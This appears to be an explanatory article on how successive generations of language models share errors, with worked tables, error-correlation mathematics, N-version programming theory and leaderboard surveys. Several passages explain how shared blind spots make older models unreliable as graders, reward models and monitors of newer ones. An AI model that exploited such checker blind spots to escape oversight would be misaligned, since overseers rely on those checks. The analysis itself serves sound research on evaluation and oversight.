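# Correlated failures across successive generations of AI models

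## What it means for an older and a newer model to fail together

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers replace their models often, and each new model usually scores higher on tests than the one before it. The higher score doesn't show which errors went away. The new model may correct some of the old model's mistakes, repeat others, and make new ones.

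A *generation* is a model release that replaces an earlier one, usually from the same developer. "Older" and "newer" refer to the order of release. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a design or a training recipe, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

### How developers build a model and what they keep for the next one

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the developer collects an enormous body of text, filters out what looks useless or harmful, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts the remaining text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, first with example answers to imitate and then with rewards for good answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of both parts, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate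 versions as well as the finished models. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then added long documents. In post-training, the models that reason step by step learned from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task and receives a score. The team used benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, to choose between data mixes and settings.

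Much of this machinery carries over from one generation to the next. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch, so none of its parameters came from its predecessor, A.X K1. But the company kept its data pipeline "largely unchanged", reused the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and extended the older model's safety examples. It did refresh the web text and tighten the filter, and it trained the model on about 8.2 trillion tokens from a pool of 16.2 trillion. The filter was a small classifier trained to score documents using a larger model's labels.

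Older models can also help build newer ones. To prepare training data for Qwen3, the Qwen Team used one version of Qwen2.5 to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean it up, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team also used Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding variants to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code as training data. In post-training, the team dropped practice questions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could already answer without step-by-step reasoning. For some tasks, the same older model scored the newer model's answers against a reference, and the team used the score as the reward. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and the model that supplies the outputs is the *teacher*. According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), an earlier Qwen3 coding model served as the newer one's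 teacher and also wrote questions for it.

Developers also use other developers' models as teachers. The European project behind *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) used one Qwen2.5 model to write new answers to mathematics questions and another to judge candidate answers. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a Japanese model fitted their document filter to Qwen3-32B's annotations. The raw text overlaps as well. SK Telecom's largest English source was a public corpus from NVIDIA, and Ettinger and colleagues used largely the same types of sources as other open projects. A family name is therefore an imperfect guide to what two models have in common.

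### One table of 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer gives an older and a newer model the same 1,000 questions. The older model scores 70% and the newer one 80%.

| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Older model wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 120 questions that both models get wrong are *shared errors*. The 80 that only the older model gets right are *negative flips*, and the 180 that only the newer one gets right are *positive flips*. The ten-point gain in the table is the net effect of these flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used these terms for image classifiers. Its motivating example was a photo software update that makes new mistakes on a user's old pictures, which feels like a step backward even if average accuracy has improved. *Regression Bugs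 Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) then measured negative flips on text tasks.

*Coverage* is the share of the newer model's errors on which the older model is right. Here it is 80 out of 200, or 40%. If the errors were independent, the older model would fail equally often whether or not the newer one did. It would then fail on 30% of those 200, or 60, and get the other 140 right, for a coverage of 70%. The table has 120 shared errors, twice as many as independence predicts.

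The 40% is invented but plausible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define coverage almost the same way, but count the errors of whichever model is more accurate. They compared 15 models with downloadable parameters, using each model's internal activity to determine whether it classified claims as true or false. Average coverage was 39% with one method of reading that activity and 43% with another. Most of their pairs were not successive generations, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of number to expect.

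Measuring coverage also requires knowing the right answers. Without them, a developer can see only where the two models disagree, which in this example is a noisy signal of the newer model's errors. Exactly one model is right on 260 questions, and it is the newer model on 180 of them. A developer who investigated all 260 would find 80 errors in the newer model and 180 false alarms.

Comparing the two models' answers exposes a shared error only if the models give different wrong answers, which can happen only when a question has more than two options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among the 15 models tested, those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, about 104 of the 120 shared errors would look like agreement. The other 16 would show up as disagreements, raising the number of exposed errors from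 80 to 96 out of 200.

Some of a model's errors are due to chance in training. Yan and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, starting from different random values. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. So when an older and a newer model differ on an example, the cause may be chance rather than a change in data or method.

Other errors recur every time. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small models 529 estimation problems, with about 350 attempts per model on each problem. In the median model, differences between problems accounted for about 91% of the variation in error, and differences between attempts accounted for the rest. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This is a *blind spot*, a recognisable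 kind of input on which a model fails reliably. However, this pattern explained a median of only 17% of the problem-level error. The remainder is also reliable, but it has no such simple description, so it does not count as a blind spot.

### Three reasons for a shared error

Two models may miss the same question because it is hard for anyone, because the answer key is wrong, or because the models share data, teachers or training targets. Only the third cause comes from how developers build models.

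Differences in question difficulty can produce the entire table, even if the models share no data or teacher. Suppose that neither model ever misses 500 easy questions, and that on the other 500 the older model fails 60% of the time and the newer one 40%, independently of each other. Both then fail on 500 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 120 questions, and the remaining cells also match the table at 80, 180 and 620. An excess of shared errors over the 60 expected under independence is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a newer model inherited anything.

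The number of questions that every model fails depends partly on the question format. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, and at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 questions from the same test, and in one run of that version every model failed 10 of them. When options are given, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly, so a large group of models seldom all fail the same question.

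On 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, all 67 models in Chen's larger pool failed together on 17, or 5.2%. Some of those 17 may not be truly hard, because Chen's automatic grader may have rejected correct answers. The best model in the pool scored only 83.6%, while Ettinger and colleagues report 96.2% for a mid-sized open model on MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. The versions and grading differ, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to raise that suspicion.

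*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, distinguishes three kinds of error. A *model error*, the only kind that counts against the model, is a wrong answer to a sound question. A *grader error* occurs when the grading program rejects a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote the formula in a different but equivalent form. A *benchmark error* is a flaw in the test itself, such as an incorrect reference solution, an ambiguity or a missing assumption.

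When an answer key is wrong, good models fail together because they all give the correct answer and are all marked wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, used this to find bad questions. The researchers checked by hand every multiple-choice question for which at most one model's answer matched the key. Two had wrong keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see. Joint failure is therefore a reason to check the key, though most such failures may have other causes.

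The share of errors that come from bad questions tends to grow as models improve. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong and both models answered those questions correctly. Fixing the keys cuts the shared errors from 120 to 100 and raises coverage only from 40% to 44%. For a later model that scores 97%, the same 20 keys would account for two-thirds of its 30 apparent errors. By early 2025, the percentage of flawed questions on four well-known tests, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, was already higher than the error rates reported for leading models, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025).

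An older and a newer model may also fail together because they were built in similar ways. If both learn from the same filtered text, both may lack whatever the filter removed. If both learn from one teacher model, both may pick up its misconceptions. If both are trained toward the same tests, a weakness the tests don't cover may go unfixed in both. Some statistical evidence supports a family effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a large survey, found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It also found more overlap between accurate models, whoever made them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs, though their 15 models were small and their task was unusual.

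The three reasons can also overlap. Benchmark labels stay fixed after release, and developers copy them, mistakes included, into later benchmarks and into the data for reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces this process across seven benchmarks. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, compared with 38% for its peers, which suggests that the model had learned from the test or that its developer had tuned it too closely to the test. A language model trained on rewards from such a model could learn the mislabeled answers as correct.

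Counting shared errors cannot separate these causes. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that common training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the same correlation in their results. Their audit flagged 5.5% of the problems as possible key errors, and removing those changed the average error per problem by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of common training requires changing the training and asking the same questions again.

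### Why developers need to know

Developers use language models to grade benchmarks, filter pretraining text, supply rewards and monitor deployed models. Gorbett and colleagues point out that in all these uses, nobody is alerted when the checker agrees with the model it checks, and agreement looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong.

If the two models in the table give the same wrong answer whenever they both err, they agree on 740 questions and are wrong on 120 of those, about 16%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar quantity on three language-understanding tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes too often. Depending on the test and the correction, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false.

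Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help. On the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote among them scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models tended to be wrong together and so wrong answers won the vote.

A shared error does more harm when the older model's checks are used to train the newer one. A mistake the older model misses while grading a test only makes the score wrong, but one it misses while assigning rewards is reinforced in the newer model, and one it misses while filtering data enters the training text. The Qwen Team guarded against part of this by giving the older model a reference answer to compare with the newer model's answer. This protects the newer model even where both models would make the same mistake, provided the reference is right and the older model compares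 the answers correctly.

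## The mathematics of shared error

In the table of 1,000 questions, the older and newer models share 120 errors, twice the 60 expected if their errors were independent. This ratio is awkward for comparing pairs of models because its largest possible value depends on how accurate the models are. Researchers more often report the error correlation, ρ, which is calculated from the two models' error rates and the share of questions that both get wrong.

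### Two error rates and a correlation

Let E₁ equal 1 on every question the older model gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and define E₂ in the same way for the newer model. The average of E₁ is the older model's error rate, p₁, and the average of E₂ is the newer model's, p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only where both models are wrong, so its average is the shared error rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which here means the shared error rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

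shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

In the table, p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.2 and the shared error rate is 0.12. With these values, the formula gives 0.12 = 0.06 + ρ × 0.183, so ρ is about 0.33. The term p₁p₂ accounts for the 60 shared errors expected by chance, and the correlation term accounts for the other 60.

The error rates also limit how far the errors can overlap. Two models can't be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong at all, and if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

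max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ shared error rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two models' accuracy scores only loosely limit how often both are wrong on the same question. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. The shared error rate can then be anything from 0 to 5%, and would be 0.5% if the errors were independent. If the 5% model is the newer one, the older model's coverage (the share of the newer model's errors it would catch) could be anything from 100% to zero, and would be 90% under independence.

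The bounds also limit ρ, and its maximum falls as the two error rates move apart. In the table there can be at most 200 shared errors, which would put ρ at 0.76. Suppose instead that the older model is wrong 30% of the time and the newer one only 3%. Even if the older model fails on every question that the newer one fails on, so that coverage is zero, ρ is only 0.27. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a fraction of its maximum. For the table, ρ is 43% of its maximum. Without this adjustment, a falling correlation between distant generations may reflect only the widening gap in accuracy.

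A low correlation doesn't make a model a good checker if the model is inaccurate. Suppose the developer in the example has an even older model, which is wrong on half the questions and whose errors correlate with the newest model's at only 0.2. The formula gives a shared error rate of 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. Shared errors rise from 120 to 140, and coverage drops from 40% to 30%. The less accurate model would also disagree with the newest model on 360 questions that the newest model answers correctly, up from 180. Its correlation would have to fall to 0.1 to match the more accurate checker's coverage.

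### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The theory of where such correlations come from predates language models. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Because every version costs money, the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls and railway signalling. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again.

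Its early supporters hoped that teams who worked independently would produce programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. They treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that a population of programmers might write. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

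probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, so on average two independently written versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a random version fails with probability θ = 0.1 on half the inputs and θ = 0.5 on the other half. It fails on 30% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 9%. They actually both fail on 13%, since ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.13. The extra 0.04 is the variance of θ. Once one version has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from 30% to 43%, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of aircraft software, for which landing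 in severe wind shear is harder than level flight on a clear day. Hughes had reached a similar model for hardware. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for both.

Even very reliable programs have this problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When the calculation includes the variation in difficulty between inputs, the vote needs seventeen programs to reach that target.

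Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

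A covariance can be negative. If, on the same inputs, method B fails 50% of the time where method A fails 10% of the time, and 10% where A fails 50%, each method still fails on 30% of inputs overall. But both fail together on only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, less than the 9% expected under independence. The same formula applies to the earlier example of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, where both models find the same half hard. The covariance there is +0.06, which accounts for all the excess shared errors in the table.

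Negative covariance may be rare in practice. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system. They cite two estimates by Littlewood and Miller, a positive one from programs that students had written independently and a negative one from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Using different methods can still help when the covariance isn't negative. A pair that mixes methods A and B fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because θ_Aθ_B can't exceed the average of θ_A² and θ_B². However, the mixed pair can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs.

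### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The students' programs came from the best-known test of the independence assumption, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that common tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program.

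Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Individual pairs ranged from the maximum possible overlap in failures to none. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, which puts the pair at the upper Fréchet bound. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any Virginia program. Both extremes are compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's result because it concerns the average over many pairs.

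About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some tested only whether the angle between them was zero, though it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they tested and didn't claim that N-version programming was useless. Littlewood and colleagues note that groups of three of the 27 programs, deciding by vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

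The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, who supported the method, objected that a small class project with loose development methods and little testing was not a fair trial. They pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams used six programming languages. The 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

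Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA papers reported faults, not failure rates, and so hadn't tested independence. Faults don't have to be identical to cause failures on the same input, and some quite different faults had done so in the 27 programs. The reply also cites a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used development methods close to UCLA's and had Kelly as one of its researchers. That study also rejected independence, which makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students.

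The critics had a better case on testing. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, fewer than 12% of the 61 faults found in a set of twenty programs showed any positive correlation. Most of the common faults were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification, much as an ambiguous benchmark question can make two good models fail together. A later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called fault correlation a debatable topic.

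Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the faulty versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails when it gives no result. They are right about a flight computer, which has to keep working. But Joseph's definition suits a developer who only wants an older model to flag a newer one's mistakes, because a mistake then goes unnoticed only if both models give the same wrong answer.

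### What a different method means for two generations

In the software theory, a method is everything that shapes the finished program, including the people, the specification and the tests. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its training recipe: the data, filters, teachers, rewards and benchmarks. θ(x) is then the share of training runs with that recipe that would produce a model that gets question x wrong. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values, like those that produced Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers, fit Eckhardt and Lee's model. An older and a newer language model with different recipes are closer to Littlewood and Miller's model.

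A new recipe can still produce a model that tends to fail on the same questions as the older one. If a developer trains a larger model on more of the same kind of text, θ may fall almost everywhere while the same questions remain the hardest, and the covariance would then stay positive. For the older model to catch more errors than independence predicts, its recipe has to be relatively strong where the newer one is weak. This could happen if the older model was trained on a kind of text that a later filter removed.

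How often two models fail together depends on their accuracy as well as the covariance of their failures. Suppose models trained with the newer recipe fail 10% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Two such models, trained separately, would both fail on 5% of questions. If one of them is instead paired with an older model that fails 50% of the time on the first half and 30% on the second, the covariance is negative, but both models fail on 7% of questions. A second model trained with the newer recipe is therefore a sensible baseline for any claim that older models are useful as checkers.

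All of this assumes that the two developments are independent for any given input, which is often untrue of successive generations. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, analysed software projects that share influences such as test cases or corrections to the specification. Under these influences, the probability that both versions fail on a given input x is θ_A(x)θ_B(x) plus a second covariance, which reflects how the shared influences move the two failure probabilities together or apart.

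When an older model helps train a newer one, their failures can become correlated. Suppose half of all models trained with the older recipe get a certain question wrong, and one of these models is the teacher. The newer model fails 40% of the time if its teacher is wrong and 10% of the time if its teacher is right, or 25% of the time overall. If the two models' failures were independent, both would fail 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time. The actual rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

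Dependence between models can also reduce joint failures. If the developer collects the older model's mistakes and trains the newer model on corrections, the 40% and 10% might swap, and the joint failure rate would drop to 5%. Salako and Strigini likewise found that deliberate dependence between two projects, such as a rule that they must use different algorithms, can sometimes make the combined system more reliable than complete isolation would.

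This framework doesn't fully separate errors caused by difficulty from errors caused by common training. Salako and Strigini point out that if two isolated teams learned from the same textbooks, the resulting blind spots are already part of both difficulty functions. Web text shared by two generations of models has the same effect. Estimating θ for a recipe would also take many separately trained models, and developers usually release only one. A single pair of models is enough to calculate the correlation in the table, but not the covariance between their recipes.

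### More than two models

A developer with several generations of models might let them vote, or build a router, a program that picks which model should answer each question. Chen gives an upper limit on the accuracy of all such schemes. If every model is wrong on a question, any method that picks one of their answers is wrong too, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. The idea comes from earlier work on combining classifiers. The limit doesn't apply to a system that uses the models' answers to write a new one.

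With the two models in the table, the all-wrong rate is 12%, which puts the ceiling at 88%. The newer model alone scores 80%, so a perfect router could add eight points by sending the 80 negative flips to the older model.

Eckhardt and Lee showed why voting can fall well short of the ceiling. A majority vote helps on inputs that most programs handle correctly, but hurts on inputs that most get wrong. On inputs where 60% of programs fail, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and the rate climbs towards 100% as more programs join.

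The error rates and ρ determine the all-wrong rate for two models but, as Chen notes, not for three or more. The table illustrates this with two imaginary pools of three models, A, B and C. It shows which models are wrong on each of four equally common types of test question.

| Question type | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
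| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two of the four types, or half the time. Any two models are wrong together on exactly one type, or a quarter of the time, as expected if their errors were independent (½ × ½). Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in pool 1 and ¼ in pool 2, compared with ⅛ if all three models were independent.

The ceiling is thus 100% in pool 1 and 75% in pool 2. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would reach the 75% ceiling in pool 2 but score only 25% in pool 1, because two wrong models outvote the right one on three of the four question types. A developer can't tell from pairwise correlations which pool it has.

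Even when correlations are low, there can also be a group of questions that no model gets right. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and on the rest each model fails 20% of the time, independently. Each model is wrong 24% of the time, and the correlation between any two is only 0.17. If errors were independent across all questions, ten such models would all fail on fewer than one question in a million. Instead they all fail on about 5%, and adding more models of the same kind can't push the rate below that. Chen contrasts this with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that builds joint probabilities from pairwise correlations. Fitted to the same error rates and correlation, it would predict an all-wrong rate that keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. Chen therefore recommends counting the all-wrong questions directly on a graded test before building a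 router, and using a confidence interval to allow for the small number of such questions.

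## Leaderboard surveys: do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

To count shared errors, researchers need each model's answer to each question, not just its total score. Some public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same tests, publish these answers. Two research groups used them in 2025 to compare large numbers of models, and both concluded that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

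### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

The larger survey is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues. It covers 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University. The Hugging Face models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Many of these models are individuals' adaptations of a large developer's model. The HELM models answered 14,042 questions with four options each and include proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

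For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Their baseline assumes that each model picks at random among the wrong options, so two models would agree a third of the time on four-option questions. The table compares this baseline with the observed agreement and shows which features of a pair went with higher agreement.

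| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random picks | 12.7% | 33% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to a pair's agreement rate when the other features stay the same. On HELM, the models' accuracy mattered far more than whether they shared a developer. Two average models from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on about 74%. The features in the regression explained 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face, leaving much of it unexplained.

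This measure is the share of two models' joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer, whereas the error correlation ρ reflects how often they fail together. At HELM's average rate, the older and newer models that share 120 errors would give the same wrong answer on 72 of those questions. A developer comparing their answers would see the other 48 as disagreements.

Some pairs of models agreed on almost all their shared errors. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which also handles images, agreed with the text-only Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of theirs. Kim and colleagues suppose that Meta built the newer model on the older one, which would explain the match. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, even two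 copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting values, disagreed on about a tenth of the images. The near-perfect match between text-unicorn and Palmyra therefore looks more like the result of a common underlying model, or a mix-up in the records, than of two companies arriving at the same mistakes separately.

The link with accuracy may have nothing to do with how developers train models. Accurate models share fewer errors, and the ones that remain are an unusual selection. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong and that good models all give the true answer to those questions. The models are then marked wrong on all 20 while giving the same answers. Those 20 make up a sixth of the errors shared by two models with 120 in common, but half of those shared by two better models with only 40. Tempting wrong options would have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues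 acknowledge part of this problem, noting that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that more accurate models may prefer them.

### CAPA and the trend across 130 models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which also takes into account the models' correct answers and their confidence.

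The calculation starts with observed agreement. A language model gives each option a probability. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random using its own probabilities. If the older model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the newer one gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, their agreement on that question is 0.35 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.40. Observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

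The next quantity is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With four options per question:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ 3

CAPA is then the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

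CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If both models are always fully confident and give the same wrong answer on 72 of their 120 shared errors, they agree on 620 + 72 = 692 of the 1,000 questions in the table, so observed agreement is 0.692. Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.58. CAPA is therefore 0.112 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.27. A CAPA of 0 would mean that the models agree no more often than unrelated models with the same accuracies, and 1 would mean complete agreement.

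Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. To keep distillation and repeated training of one model from producing the result, they compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

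Models from different developers can still be directly linked, because a developer may use another company's model as a teacher, as in the EuroLLM project. The rise was also steeper among instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow users' requests. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for this step. For one pair, Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the CAPA was 0.04 between the base versions and 0.17 between the instruction-tuned versions.

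Part of the trend may be due to guessing by the weakest models. A model that picks its answers at random has a CAPA of about zero with every other model. The 130 models include some with only a few hundred million parameters, so similarity could rise from the lowest group upwards because better models guess less. Guessing would not explain a rise among models that already answer most questions from knowledge.

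### More accurate does not mean newer

Neither survey orders its models by release date, so neither directly shows whether newer models err more alike. Newer models are usually more accurate, and Kim and colleagues suggest that they therefore err more alike, but a small new model can score below a large old one. Goel and colleagues compare models of similar accuracy from different developers, whereas a model and its successor usually differ in accuracy and come from the same developer.

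The appendix to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes regression results on model recency. The regression for the Hugging Face models has a variable labelled "generation". With accuracy and other features held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's generation raised agreement by only about 0.3 percentage points. In a separate experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The regression marked five of them as their company's latest, and being the latest had no statistically significant effect on how similar the errors were.

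These results don't rule out a trend over time. If newer models make more similar mistakes because they are more accurate, a regression that adjusts for accuracy will show little separate effect of recency. A hiring simulation that did not adjust for accuracy found that slightly more applicants got no interviews when all employers used the latest models than when they used models chosen at random.

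### Adding question difficulty to the null model

The two surveys' null models account for accuracy but treat all questions as equally hard. Differences in difficulty alone can produce a positive CAPA, even if nothing in the models' training is similar. In the earlier example with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the two models failed independently within each group, yet they still had 120 shared errors. If they picked their wrong answers at random from three options, they would match on 40 of those, and CAPA would be 0.19.

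*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much this affects the results. "Monoculture" here means that separately developed models behave too much alike. The paper challenges the survey, which Garg also co-wrote with Kim.

They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each model j has an ability θⱼ. Each question i has a difficulty parameter dᵢ, where a higher value means an easier question, and a discrimination parameter aᵢ, which determines how strongly ability affects the answer. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is:

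Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 16% at −1, 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

Suppose an older model has ability 0 and a newer one ability 1, and that half the questions are easy (d = 1) and half are hard (d = −1), all with a = 1. The older model answers 84% of the easy questions and 16% of the hard ones correctly, and the newer model answers 98% and 50%. If the models fail independently on each question, both are wrong on 0.4% of the easy questions and 42% of the hard ones, or 21% overall. A null model based only on their overall error rates, 50% and 26%, would predict 13%. The remaining eight points would then count as excess similarity, although question difficulty explains all of them.

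Jo and colleagues fitted this statistical model to the results of 72 AI models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They then subtracted the predicted probability of a correct answer from the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and calculated how strongly these differences correlated between models. A positive correlation would mean that two models succeed and fail together more often than expected from their abilities and the questions' difficulty.

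The main analysis gave every answer option its own difficulty, so choosing the right option and avoiding each wrong one counted as separate tasks. This accounts for wrong options that attract many models. If nearly every model wrongly picks option C, the fitted model rates avoiding C as hard and therefore predicts the agreement. Treating each question as a single item gave similar results.

Three of the four null models compared left widespread positive correlations: the ones from the two 2025 surveys, and item response theory with all difficulties set equal. The fourth was the full item response theory model, which lets difficulty vary. With it, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

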